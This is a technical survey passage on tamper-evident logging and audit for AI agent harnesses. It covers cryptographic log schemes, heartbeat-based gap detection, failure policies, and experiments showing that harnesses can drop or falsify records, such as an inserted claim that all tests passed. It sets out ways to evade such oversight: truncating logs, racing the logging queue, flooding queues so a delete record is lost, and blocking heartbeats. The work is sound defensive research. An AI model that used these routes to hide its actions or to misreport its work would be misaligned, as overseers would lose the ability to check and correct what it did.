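The machine then erases the old aggregate, the record's own MAC and the key. After entry 3, the only aggregate it holds is g_3. To pass off the first two entries as the whole log, an intruder would need g_2, which the machine has erased and nobody can recompute without k_1 and k_2. The log also takes up less space than Schneier and Kelsey's, whose hashes and tags add at least 64 bytes to every entry at modern key lengths.

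A failed check, however, doesn't show where the damage is. If someone changes one character in a log of a million records, the auditor learns only that something in the log is wrong. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that tamper-evident systems often raise false alarms after ordinary crashes, because a crash can destroy tags or records still in memory.

Ma and Tsudik's design keeps two aggregate tags with different starting keys, one for auditors and one for the trusted machine, so auditors can check the log without help. But because the MAC key used to check tags can also create them, a dishonest auditor could rewrite the log and deceive other auditors until the trusted machine checked its own tag.

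Public-key versions remove that danger. The logging machine signs with a private key that it replaces after each entry, while the public key stays the same. Anyone can use the public key to verify the log, but not to forge it. This also prevents delayed detection, since auditors no longer depend on the trusted machine. Holt adapted Schneier and Kelsey's scheme in this way in 2006, but his version still allowed truncation. Ma and Tsudik's later version aggregates the signatures to prevent both truncation and delayed detection.

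Public-key signatures take longer to compute. On a 1.73 GHz laptop, the fastest of the three signature schemes that Ma and Tsudik tested took 5.55 milliseconds to sign an entry and replace the key, and about 21 seconds to verify 10,000 entries. That is far too slow for logging everything an operating system does, but acceptable for an agent whose tool calls take seconds.

### The gap between an event and its protection

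These schemes assume that the machine protects a record as soon as the event happens. In practice there is a delay, and *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) showed that attackers can exploit it. *Faster Yet Safer* (Hoang, Wu and Yuan) explains how the delay arises in Linux. The kernel, the core of the operating system, puts each log message in a queue, and a separate program later takes the message out, adds the cryptographic protection and stores it. The delay grows as the machine gets busier.

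An attacker can therefore set off a burst of events, gain full control while the records of the break-in are still in the queue, and change or remove them. The logging program then makes valid tags for the edited records. According to Hoang and colleagues, this attack broke every existing secure logging system for Linux except the one that Paccagnella and colleagues designed in response. Ahmad and colleagues say an attacker needs only a few hundred milliseconds, while existing systems often leave records unprotected for tens of seconds.

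A harness has the same problem if it runs a tool call first and logs it afterwards. If the command in H#42 had exploited a flaw that gave the attacker control of the harness's machine, the attacker could have removed H#42 before it entered the hash chain. The harness can prevent this by adding the record to the chain and replacing the key before it sends the command. Bindschaedler and colleagues' timings suggest that the delay would be negligible.

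Paccagnella and colleagues' system, KennyLoggings, computes a tag for each message inside the kernel before the message enters the queue. It uses a new key for every message because, with one key per period as in Bellare and Yee's scheme, an attacker who broke in partway through a period would get the key that protected the records of the break-in. Hoang and colleagues report that KennyLoggings slows programs that generate many records by 8% to 11%. On busy machines running many threads, requests to the operating system take 40% to 53% longer. To save time, KennyLoggings computes 200,000 keys in advance, which leaves 3.2 MB of secrets in memory that an attacker might be able to read through indirect leaks.

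KennyLoggings stores its tags in readable form, so it also allows truncation. Paccagnella and colleagues suggest that an administrator ask the machine to sign a known message just before each audit. An intruder who had cut off the end of the log would no longer have the key for the next position in the shortened log and couldn't produce the right tag.

Hoang and colleagues' system, QuickLog2, returns to a single aggregate tag but updates it with a much cheaper operation:

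g_i = g_(i-1) ⊕ MAC(k_i, r_i)

The sign ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. XOR gives the same result whatever order the strings are combined in, so if two records shared a key, an intruder could swap them without changing the aggregate. QuickLog2 prevents this by using each key only once. It signs a 256-byte message in 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings, and keeps 48 bytes of secrets in memory.

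### NITRO

An auditor who uses QuickLog2 still can't locate the damage. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with NITRO, which keeps an XOR aggregate in memory and occasionally saves an encrypted copy of it with the log. Suppose NITRO saves a copy every 1,000 records, and an intruder changes record 5,400. The auditor recomputes the copies and finds that only the first five match, so the first 5,000 records are intact.

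NITRO encrypts these copies so that intruders can't use them for truncation. Besides the signing key, it keeps a secret state, from which it derives a new state, a new key and, when needed, a random-looking mask x_i. It encrypts g_i by saving g_i ⊕ x_i. The auditor knows the starting state and can recompute every mask, but an intruder finds only the current state and can't work backwards from it to earlier masks.

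Zhao and colleagues define their security goal, forward authenticity, as a game between an attacker and an auditor. The attacker chooses a series of records, and the system signs them. The attacker then receives the current key and state, the final aggregate tag, and encrypted copies of the aggregate as it stood after each record. The attacker wins by presenting a log and a tag that the auditor accepts, although at least one original record is missing or different. Adding records after the original ones doesn't count as a win. A system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

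KennyLoggings fails this test because an attacker can always win by presenting the first few records with the tag stored beside them. The researchers prove that an attacker can beat NITRO only by breaking the underlying cryptography or guessing a tag. NITRO's tags are 64 bits long, so a guess has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of being right. The proof assumes that the machine signs the records of the break-in before the attacker gains full control, and that it actually erases the old secrets.

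NITRO gives each processor core its own key, state and tag, so the cores don't have to wait for each other. On the researchers' 36-core machine, the keys and states took up about 1.2 KB. The auditor must check each core's log separately and merge the records by timestamp. Unlike KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, NITRO doesn't require changes to the kernel's code.

The researchers report that NITRO cut the extra processor time used for logging by a factor of 10 to 25 in stress tests and 2 to 10 with ordinary programs such as a web browser. They also counted the records each system dropped in seven stress tests. One of the systems was eAudit, a fast logger without cryptographic protection, which they tested both unchanged and with NITRO's signing method added.

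| System | Records lost across the seven tests |
|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 31–98% |
| eAudit with NITRO's signing method | 10–52% |
| eAudit | 0–5% |
| NITRO | 0–2.2% |

QuickLog2's high losses are weak evidence about its cryptography, because it relies on Linux's standard audit program, which discards records when it can't keep up. But eAudit's results show that adding signatures to a fast logger can make it lose many more records unless the designers also change how it buffers and moves them. Overload creates gaps even when nobody attacks, as the next section discusses.

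In two simulated attacks, each run 20 times, NITRO detected the tampering and identified the unaltered records every time. Like other tests of sound cryptography, these mainly show that the program works as designed.

A variant, NITRO-R, reduces the load further by dropping repeated events before signing. It treats two events as duplicates if the same program makes the same request with the same arguments within a second. Zhao and colleagues recommend the ordinary version for financial systems and other uses that need a more complete log. An auditor might need to know, for example, that an agent sent a payment twice.

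### Storage that an intruder can't rewrite

Cryptography can reveal that someone has deleted records, but it can't restore them. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion takes hardware that can't erase what it has written, such as a write-once disc drive or a printer. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through computer networks in the 1980s, attached a printer to a computer for this purpose.

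| Storage | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once media | Someone must replace full drives by hand | A compromised machine can lie about what is on the drive when someone reads it remotely |
| Cloud object lock | The company pays for storage until the retention period ends, even for records it no longer wants | Records are exposed until upload, and some settings let privileged users lift the lock |
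| Remote copy | Every machine needs a fast, reliable connection | An intruder can cut the connection, or attack the remote server too |
| Dedicated audit device | Every machine needs extra hardware | An intruder can block remote access to the device until someone recovers the machine |

An object lock is a cloud storage setting that blocks attempts to delete or overwrite a stored file for a chosen period. It protects the version that the company uploaded. An intruder with permission to upload may still be able to store a newer version under the same name, so auditors need to check which version they are reading. The company also has to trust the cloud provider to enforce the lock.

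A remote copy protects records only if the intruder can't log in to the remote server with credentials from the first machine. The remote server's administrator could still alter the copy, which is one reason to anchor the log by placing its latest hash with an outside party. Schneier and Kelsey say that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection could send each record to the trusted machine and wouldn't need their scheme. With a slower connection, the company has to decide how much it is willing to lose. If it expected a takeover every minute, they say, the machine should send its records at least once or twice a minute.

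Speed is the main obstacle to sending every record immediately. Ahmad and colleagues found that a USB 3.0 drive could store about 12,000 blocks of 512 bytes per second when the blocks were sent one at a time, and 41 times as many when they were grouped. A modern machine can produce hundreds of thousands of log entries per second, so most systems group them, which gives attackers time to tamper with the entries waiting to be sent. Agents make tool calls much less often. A harness that makes a few thousand calls over several hours could wait for a remote server to confirm each record before running the command. At 50 milliseconds per confirmation, this would add only a few minutes in total.

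Ahmad and colleagues designed a separate audit device, HardLog, for machines that produce too many records for this. Their prototype is a small computer board that connects to the main machine by USB and accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Only an administrator with the right cryptographic key can delete records. When a program tries to do something that often precedes an attack, such as starting another program or changing its privileges, the machine waits until the device has received all records so far. The machine lets more common events, such as reading a file, go ahead at once and sends their records within 15 milliseconds. HardLog slowed a range of ordinary programs by an average of 6.3%.

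The 15-millisecond limit leaves a small gap if an attacker gains control through one of the common events. The device can also fill up, although the researchers estimate 64 GB would last a few months. When it is nearly full, it stops accepting records, and the main machine halts any program that would generate more until the administrator frees space. Zhao and colleagues consider such hardware impractical in the cloud, where many agents run on rented machines.

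Protected storage and cryptographic tags work well together. HardLog preserves most of the records from before a takeover, while a system such as QuickLog2 or NITRO tags each record immediately, which reveals any tampering during HardLog's 15-millisecond delay in storing records. Hoang et al. and Zhao et al. both suggest this combination.

### Records written after the takeover

None of these defences makes a record trustworthy if the intruder already controlled the machine when it wrote the record. The intruder can make the machine sign a false record, and a write-once drive will preserve it. If the database signs its own records, an intruder who controls only the collector can't forge a version of D#903 in which the database refuses the command, but can still leave out D#903 and store H#43 as entry 4.

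Ma and Tsudik mention designs in which a remote server or a hardware component regularly helps renew the machine's keys. A stolen key becomes useless after the next renewal, but this protects later records only once the intruder has gone.

The auditor may not know which records came after the takeover. If the intruder leaves the old entries alone and keeps adding plausible new ones, the log shows no sign of the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful attacker could also log a fake attack hours after the real one. An auditor who mistook the fake attack for the start of the break-in would trust several hours of records that the intruder had controlled.

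## How can missing records be noticed, and what should the system then do?

A record can be genuine, signed and safe on the machine that wrote it but never reach anyone who needs it. In the table-deletion example, the harness might write H#42 correctly, but a network attacker could block it or an overloaded program could discard it on the way to the collector. The collector then has to detect that H#42 is missing.

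### Gaps in the numbering

The collector can detect a missing record because each signed record carries a running number. For example, the harness writes H#41, H#42 and then H#43, the agent's report. If H#42 disappears, the collector can detect the gap as soon as H#43 arrives, because 43 doesn't follow 41. An attacker can't close the gap by renumbering H#43, since the harness's signature covers the number.

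Each emitter needs its own series of numbers. If the harness, the approval service and the database shared one, they would have to agree on who takes the next number before any of them could write a record. A gap would also not show whose record was missing.

Networks sometimes deliver messages out of order, so the collector should wait briefly before raising an alarm. If no delivery takes longer than three seconds, a gap that remains three seconds after H#43 arrives means that H#42 isn't coming. The collector can then request it again from the harness. If the harness no longer has it, the auditor at least knows that exactly one record is missing and that the harness wrote it between H#41 and H#43. This is too late for a monitor meant to stop the deletion, because H#43 comes after the deletion.

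Sardianos and colleagues propose numbering five kinds of event separately: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and task handoffs between agents. An action that bypasses all five recorders leaves no gap in the numbering (see the next section). Sardianos and colleagues therefore want the operator to sign and publish, before the system starts, a list of the channels it records and those it knows it does not record. An investigator can then tell whether evidence has gone missing or the operator never promised to collect it.

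### The last record leaves no gap

If an attacker blocks H#43 and the harness writes nothing more, the collector holds H#41 and H#42 with no visible gap. It would hold the same records if the harness had finished after H#42. If the attacker cuts the connection just before H#42 and keeps it cut, the collector never receives a record that the agent sent the delete command. Truncating a stored log exploits the same weakness, but blocking records requires only control of the network.

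When a run ends normally, a closing record with the final number solves the problem. During a run, the harness can send heartbeats, which are short signed messages at regular intervals, even when it has nothing to report. The signature on the n-th heartbeat is:

σ_n = Sign(sk_H, encode("heartbeat", harness, run, n, latest number, latest hash, time))

Here sk_H is the harness's private key. The first heartbeat after H#43 contains the latest number, 43, so a collector that has received records only up to H#42 can detect that H#43 is missing. The heartbeat's own number, n, prevents an attacker from substituting an old heartbeat whose latest number was 42. The hash lets the collector confirm that its copy of the chain matches the harness's. The component that writes the records should also send the heartbeats, because a separate health-check program might keep sending them after logging fails.

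To hide H#43, the attacker now has to block the heartbeats too, and the collector can treat a long enough silence as an alarm.

Heartbeats report what the harness has written, and the collector can report what it has stored by sending the harness signed acknowledgements. Each one confirms that the collector has stored the harness's records up to a given number. The harness keeps every record until an acknowledgement covers it and resends any that remain unconfirmed. The collector uses the record numbers to discard duplicates. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, has its own acknowledgements, but they confirm only that the other machine received the bytes, not that the collector stored them.

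Fernández Rocha, in *Closing the delivery gap*, describes adding acknowledgements and retries to a message pipeline whose senders couldn't tell which messages it had stored. The pipeline then delivered 20,000 messages without loss, even when some first attempts failed. This was one engineer's demonstration, with no attacker trying to interfere.

Signed acknowledgements also help against a dishonest collector. If the collector denies having received H#42, the harness can produce the collector's signature. If the harness waits for the acknowledgement of H#42 before sending the delete command, an attacker who blocks the record also blocks the deletion.

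### How long to wait before raising an alarm

Suppose the harness sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the network delivers each one within 3 seconds, and the collector restarts a timer whenever one arrives. If no heartbeat is missing, the longest wait between two arrivals is 13 seconds, which happens when one heartbeat arrives instantly and the next takes the full 3 seconds. A timer shorter than 13 seconds would sometimes raise a false alarm.

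The last heartbeat before an attack might have taken 3 seconds to arrive. The 13-second timer would then start 3 seconds late, so the alarm goes off at most 16 seconds after the harness sent that heartbeat. The two machines' clocks don't have to be synchronized, because the collector measures the wait on its own clock.

Real networks also lose messages. If 1% of heartbeats disappear, an alarm that reacts to a single miss goes off falsely about once every 100 heartbeats. The collector can instead wait for k misses in a row, which sets the limit at 10k + 6 seconds. If losses are independent, false alarms then occur about once every 10 / 0.01^k seconds.

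| Misses in a row before the alarm | Longest time from sending the last delivered heartbeat to the alarm | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 26 seconds | 28 hours |
| 3 | 36 seconds | 116 days |
| 4 | 46 seconds | 32 years |

A company with 1,000 harnesses would get a false alarm about every three hours even if it waited for three misses, though waiting that long looks like a good compromise for a single harness.

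The extra 20 seconds could matter, however. Suppose the harness sent the last heartbeat that got through at 13:59:58, and an attacker then cut the collector off from all three emitters. An alarm after one miss would go off by 14:00:14, 11 seconds before the harness sends the delete command. An alarm after three misses might not go off until 14:00:34, eight seconds after the database executes the command.

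The false-alarm figures also assume that heartbeats are lost independently, but real losses tend to come in bursts. When a router restarts or a cable fails, every heartbeat is lost until the connection returns. At 10-second intervals, 1% of heartbeats is about 86 a day. If the harness lost all of them in one-minute outages, six at a time, there would be about 14 outages a day, and each would set off the three-miss alarm. The average loss would be the same as in the table, but the company would get about 14 false alarms a day instead of one every 116 days. It should therefore measure how long its outages last as well as how many messages it loses. Sending each heartbeat by two routes that don't share equipment would also help.

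Attackers don't block heartbeats at random either. An attacker who knows the rule could block two out of every three and never trigger the alarm. But the third still contains the latest number, so this would delay the discovery of a missing record by only about half a minute.

### Records that go missing by accident

Before treating a gap as an attack, the company has to check whether its own software caused it. Many companies collect records from their programs with OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit that usually holds records in a queue of limited size and sends them in batches. If the collector is slow or unreachable and the queue fills up, the toolkit discards records. Many companies also use sampling, which saves money by keeping records of only a fraction of the activity. Sampling works well for measuring how fast a service responds, but a 10% sample of agent runs would leave 90%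 of them unrecorded, so records meant for auditors should bypass sampling.

Linux's audit system has a similar weakness, because the kernel loses records when its queue (the backlog) is full. The administrator can set the kernel to ignore the loss, print a warning or halt the machine. Zhao and colleagues stress-tested secure loggers and found that some lost most of their records. They distinguish these losses from tampering and say that designers of tamper-evident systems have largely ignored them.

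Records that an emitter drops from an overloaded queue leave gaps in the sequence numbers only if the emitter numbers records when it creates them. If it numbers them as they leave the queue, the series looks complete despite the losses. Even when gaps do appear, the collector can't tell whether the queue was overloaded or an attacker on the network removed the records.

A signed drop counter helps separate the two. The harness numbers its records on creation, counts those it discards and includes the count in its heartbeats. Suppose a heartbeat gives 5,000 as the latest number and reports that 120 records were dropped because the queue was full. The collector should have 4,880 records. If it has only 4,870, then 10 are missing for some other reason. The harness should also list the numbers of the dropped records, so an auditor can see which gaps are still unexplained.

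The counter is only as reliable as the harness that signs it. A compromised harness can discard H#42 and falsely report that a full queue caused the loss. If an intruder restores the machine from an old snapshot, the counters also revert to their earlier values. A later section covers this attack.

### Hiding behind overload

An attacker can also cause the overload. Suppose the harness's queue holds 2,000 records and sends 500 a second. A malicious web page gets the agent to run a script that makes harmless database queries, which generate 5,000 records a second. The queue fills in less than half a second, and the harness then discards nine out of every ten new records. If the agent now asks to delete the table, the record of that request, H#42, has about a 90% chance of being lost. The harness is uncompromised and its drop counter is accurate, but the auditor sees only that thousands of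 records were lost to overload and can't tell that one of them was a delete command.

The company can reserve a separate queue for records of dangerous actions, so that records of harmless queries can't fill it. The harness can also make the agent wait when a queue is full instead of discarding records. This is easier with agents than with most programs, because the harness decides when each tool call runs. Limiting how many calls an agent can make per minute would prevent much of the flood. A sudden overload should also trigger a separate alarm, even if the drop counter accounts for every missing record.

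### PillarBox: alerts from a machine under attack

*PillarBox* (Bowers, Hart and colleagues, 2013; revised 2014) addresses the case where an intruder is taking over the machine that must report the intrusion. Security software on the machine may detect the break-in and produce an alert before the intruder gains full control. PillarBox has to protect that alert before the intruder can delete it, and then get it to a trusted server.

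The researchers showed that an attacker can easily block an alert even if it is sent at once. They placed an attacking machine between a client and a server by deceiving the network switch that connected them, and could then drop or rewrite alerts without either end noticing. Encryption would have stopped the rewriting but not the dropping. *Methods and apparatus for secure, stealthy and reliable transmission of alert messages* (Juels, Triandopoulos and colleagues, 2015), a patent by the same team, explains why TCP's retries don't solve the problem. The attacker can delay the alert by flooding the machine with traffic, take full control of the machine, and then break off the connection before it can try again.

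PillarBox instead stores alerts in a buffer on the machine. The buffer has a fixed number of slots, and each new alert replaces the oldest. PillarBox encrypts and authenticates each alert with forward-secure keys, so an intruder who takes control of the machine a moment later can destroy the buffer but can't alter it unnoticed. At regular intervals, PillarBox sends the whole buffer to the server, including alerts it has already sent, so an alert the attacker blocks once can still get through later.

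Successive buffers normally overlap. With 10 slots, a buffer that ends with alert 40 contains alerts 31 to 40. If the next to arrive ends with alert 52, it contains 43 to 52, and the server can detect that 41 and 42 are missing. Such a gap also exposes an intruder who quickly fills the buffer with harmless messages to push out an incriminating alert. Filling it slowly doesn't hide the alert, because PillarBox resends it with each buffer until a newer message overwrites it.

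To avoid false gap alarms, a machine must send its buffer at least every T/τ seconds, where T is the number of slots and τ is the most alerts per second that a healthy machine produces. With 100 slots and at most two alerts a second, it would have to send the buffer at least every 50 seconds. The server raises a separate alarm if it receives nothing for longer than a chosen limit, which must be greater than T/τ.

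PillarBox can also hide from the intruder whether the machine has raised an alert. The buffer has a fixed size and starts out full of random data. PillarBox sends it on a fixed schedule with fresh encryption, so neither the network traffic nor the captured machine reveals whether there was an alert. Alerts have to wait for the next transmission, but the company can turn this feature off if it prefers speed.

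The researchers tested whether PillarBox could secure an alert before an intruder with the necessary privileges shut it down. The shutdown command itself triggered the alert. In 100 runs, PillarBox secured the alert in an average of 4.0 milliseconds, about 3 milliseconds before the command finished. The intruder shut it down first in about 1% of runs. In tests of 1,000 runs, this happened just under 4% of the time when the processor was 20% busy, but never when it was almost fully busy. The researchers couldn't explain this pattern, but suspected it came from how the operating system shares out processor time.

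Those results are encouraging but narrow. The tests used commands that the machine always logs, but a break-in that matches no detection rule produces no alert to protect. An alert also passes through the system's ordinary logging program and then a pipe before it reaches PillarBox, and Paccagnella and colleagues later showed that attackers can exploit this kind of delay.

For agents, the most useful part of PillarBox is probably Bowers and colleagues' suggestion to use it only for serious alerts and send ordinary logs by the usual route. A harness could likewise use it only for records of the few tool calls that delete data, move money or change permissions.

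### Continue, buffer, restrict or stop

Once the collector has raised an alarm, the company has to decide what the agent may do until the records return. For reliable networks, Bowers and colleagues recommend that if a machine's buffers stop arriving, it should be disconnected from every network service except PillarBox until they resume. They argue that this does no harm in an ordinary outage, because the machine has no network anyway, and that an attacker who blocks the buffers loses access to everything else. The argument is weaker when only the route to the collector has failed, because the rule would then stop an agent that could otherwise keep working.

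*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a 2020 catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, leaves each organisation to decide most of its response when audit logging fails. Its control AU-5 covers these failures, which include software and hardware errors, failures to capture records, and full storage, according to CSF Tools' *AU-5*. The organisation must alert named people within a period it chooses and take any further action it has decided on. That action could be overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system or ceasing to generate records, but the organisation may also decide that an alert is enough.

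An attacker could exploit two of those examples. If the collector overwrites old records when its storage is full, an intruder can erase evidence by flooding it with new ones. If the harness instead stops generating records, the same flood leaves the auditor with no record of what the agent does next.

AU-5 also has five optional additions, which NIST calls enhancements:

| Enhancement | What it adds |
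|---|---|
| AU-5(1) | A warning before storage is full |
| AU-5(2) | Real-time alerts for chosen failures |
| AU-5(3) | Limits on network traffic, beyond which the system delays or rejects it |
| AU-5(4) | Full shutdown, partial shutdown or reduced operation, unless another way of logging exists |
| AU-5(5) | Another way of logging when the main one fails |

NIST also publishes baselines, which are standard sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high importance. According to CSF Tools, the first two enhancements are only in the baseline for high-importance systems, and the other three are in none. An organisation can therefore meet the strictest baseline and still let its agents work without a log, as long as it sends the alerts.

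*AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure*, from myctrl.tools, reproduces NIST's advice that an organisation may decide that a logging failure is too minor to justify stopping a system its core work depends on. In such cases, NIST suggests a partial shutdown or reduced operation. It also accepts that a backup log may be temporary and do only part of the main log's job. For an agent, a backup that recorded only dangerous actions might be enough for a few hours.

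Stopping every agent whose heartbeats stop also gives attackers a new way to halt the whole service. An attacker who can't compromise the harness, steal a key or deceive the model may still be able to flood the collector or cut a cable. Frequent false alarms would have the same effect without an attacker, and staff would soon be tempted to turn the rule off.

The company can answer this objection by grading the response according to the harm an action could do. The four options suit different kinds of work:

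| Response | Suitable work | What an attacker gains by cutting the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and alert someone | Searching public documentation | A gap in the records of harmless work |
| Buffer records and send them later | Editing code on a separate branch | Time to attack the buffer |
| Allow only reversible actions | A long task that includes some deletions or outgoing messages | A delay to those steps |
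| Stop | Making payments | A halt to the service |

Under this policy, the coding agent in the example could keep reading code and running tests after the collector stopped responding, but it would have to wait to delete the table. A payment agent would remain vulnerable because almost everything it does is hard to reverse. Its operator would need a second route to the collector, or a second collector, so that the attacker would have to disable both.

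The grading can be wrong. Reading a customer database changes nothing in it, but an agent that can also send messages could disclose the data, and nobody can undo that. Deleting a table is reversible only while a backup survives, and in the PocketOS case the same call deleted the volume-level backups. An agent can also do a lot of harm through many small steps that each look reversible. The company should therefore limit how long an agent can work in the restricted mode and how many actions it can take.

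The grading also has to be decided before an alarm occurs. Sardianos and colleagues want the operator to set the alarm thresholds in the signed document it publishes before the system starts, and to record every intervention that an alarm triggers. Otherwise someone could quietly raise a threshold to let a particular action through.

If only the harness enforces the restriction, a compromised harness can bypass it. The approval service and the database can enforce it instead by requiring signed acknowledgements from the collector. The approval service would not grant the deletion without an acknowledgement of H#41, and the database would not execute it without one for H#42. Cutting the channel would then prevent the deletion even if the attacker controlled the harness, but the attacker could still submit a false H#42 and get a genuine acknowledgement for it.

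## What if an action was never recorded, or was recorded falsely?

Sequence numbers and heartbeats can reveal that a record was lost after the harness wrote it, but not that the harness failed to record an action at all. In the table-deletion example, a compromised harness could send the delete command without recording it and use the number 42 for its next record. The collector would receive an unbroken series, and every signature, hash and heartbeat would be correct. The harness could also sign a false H#42 in which the agent decides to keep the table.

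To catch either, an auditor needs a second writer, a party outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. In the example, the database is a second writer, and its record D#903 would expose both the missing record and the false one.

### Two histories with the same log

The first section explained that an agent that complied and one whose harness left out a violation can have identical logs. Zhao turns this observation into a proof with three main assumptions:

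- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action but never records one that it didn't take.
- Independent writers, such as an approval service run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from someone's signed-in account, that person gave it.

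An auditor applies a rule to the records to reach one of three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it yields "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Suppose the company claims that every table the agent deleted this month had a grant from the approval service, and the harness's log lists one deletion, which had a grant. The claim is true if that was the only deletion, but false if the agent also deleted a second table without a grant and the harness didn't record it. The log is the same in both cases, so a sound rule that reads only this log must return "undecidable" rather than "supported" or "contradicted".

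The same reasoning applies to any set of records that the audited party writes alone. Even if the claim is true, the same records could have come from a history with one extra violation that the audited party left out. A sound rule never answers "supported" when a claim is false, so it can't give that answer from these records. As the first section noted, hash chains and signatures don't help.

The first assumption favors the operator, since a compromised harness can also invent records. Dropping it would make the operator's claim no easier to support, because more possible histories would fit the same log. The assumption about independent writers matters more. If the approval service's staff would falsify their log to help the harness's team, the auditor in effect has records from only one writer.

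### Refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

A single violation can refute the company's claim, no matter how many other records are missing. For example, the claim is false if D#903 shows that the agent deleted a table and the approval service's log is complete for the period but contains no matching grant.

To support the claim that no unapproved deletion occurred, the auditor needs independent records that would have revealed one. Every deletion therefore has to pass through a component that keeps its own log, and the auditor has to match each deletion with a grant that covers it.

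Refutations can also be wrong, as Zhao shows with an invented case. A firm requires a person to approve its agent's external emails through a grant on a separate authorisation server, naming the recipient and the attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant. The agent's interface wrote that confirmation, so it can't replace the grant, and this one email refutes the firm's claim for the whole month. For another email, a storage migration destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour. Nobody can find a grant, but the person may well have given one, so the auditor should report a lost log rather than a violation.

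The auditor also has to establish who acted. If people and agents share a database account, D#903 shows only that someone using that account deleted the table. Giving each agent its own account is an easy way to avoid this problem.

Zhao recommends that operators settle four things before anyone examines the records: the exact policy, the actions and period the claim covers, which records will be used to judge it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. This is good advice because an operator who has already found a gap will be tempted to define the claim so that it excludes the gap.

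### What current harnesses record

Zhao's argument is about what could happen, while Dai and colleagues audited sixteen real agent frameworks. Thirteen had no audit log that would meet even a loose standard. The other three had an append-only log written by the framework itself, and one of these added a checksum that the framework also computes. Fourteen of the sixteen either keep no durable session record or rewrite or delete it in normal operation. The audit included Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, but not Claude Code, because the researchers needed public source code.

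Language models carried out the audit by reading the source code and quoting a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the remaining one partial credit. People rechecked a sample of the audit's verdicts, but none on this question.

To test whether a hash chain would help, the researchers added one to the record of aider, a coding agent, and made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model never made, that all tests had passed after the change. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs, as theory predicts.

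### Tool calls that disappeared without an attack

Records can be incomplete even when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends several in one reply, or includes an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model to try again. It records neither the rejected reply nor the rejection.

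Dai and colleagues ran the unmodified harness with GPT-5.5. Of the 412 tool calls the model sent, 37 were missing from the saved records, and the gaps affected 19 of the 28 runs. In 21 cases the model had sent several calls at once, in 14 it had used an argument that wasn't accepted, and the researchers couldn't explain the other two.

SWE-agent refused these calls, so the gap is in the evidence of what the model tried to do. That can still matter. If the model had asked to delete three tables at once, been refused, and then asked to delete one, an auditor would see only the second request.

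The researchers compared 365 unaltered records with an outside log and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Of these, 31 came from SWE-agent and two from aider. Nothing in the 33 records showed that they were misleading.

### How often readers notice a false record

Even a careful reader may not be able to spot a false record without an outside log. Dai and colleagues took 115 records from five coding harnesses working on fourteen tasks, and removed, changed or added one item in a copy of each. They kept improving the alterations until a Claude model, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than guessing.

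Three models then read the copies one at a time and judged whether each had been altered. Twenty people did the same, with three judging each copy and the majority deciding.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered copies flagged | Removals flagged | Additions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 83% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 80% |
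| People | 37% | 10% | 35% | 46% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records, so an auditor would waste a lot of time on its false alarms. Removals were generally harder to notice than additions. DeepSeek flagged 22% of removals, hardly more than the 20% of unaltered records it flagged by mistake.

The 28 runs in which aider wrote falsely gave similar results. The researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek whether each record was a faithful account. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Both doubted more of the records with an invented statement about the tests, Claude all 14 and DeepSeek 11. Yet when the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report all 14 times.

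The models identified the fault in the code in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. But they overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. Claude labelled 87% of the passages it cited as resting on something other than the agent's own words, while a mechanical check found that only 69% did. For Gemini the figures were 96% and 41%, and for DeepSeek 94% and 48%. The check's figures are themselves too high, because they count tool output that the harness had filed itself.

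Giving the models the outside log didn't make them noticeably better at finding the fault. The researchers used a program, not the models, to check for alterations against that log.

### Comparing two accounts in both directions

Dai and colleagues' outside log, which they call a ledger, has two sources. A proxy between the harness and the model copies every request and reply. The sandbox that the harness runs in records every program started and every file changed. The harness can't write to either part of the ledger.

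A program splits the harness's record and the model traffic into items, each of which is a piece of model text, the arguments of a tool call or the output of a tool. If L is the set of items in the ledger and R the set in the harness's record, the program looks for two differences:

- L \ R, the items in the ledger but not in the record, which the harness left out
- R \ L, the items in the record but not in the ledger, which the harness invented or changed

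The researchers call the second comparison the reverse check. It needs a list of exemptions because harnesses legitimately add some text of their own, such as a note that the run has ended. The exemptions depend only on an item's position in the record, so a false item can't qualify just by containing the right phrase.

The comparison found all 28 falsehoods in the aider runs. The researchers then tested the program on altered records from later runs, giving it one record at a time, as an auditor would.

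| Runs | Additions found | Changes found | Removals found | Total | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 43 of 44 | 109 of 115 | 1 or 37 of 115 |
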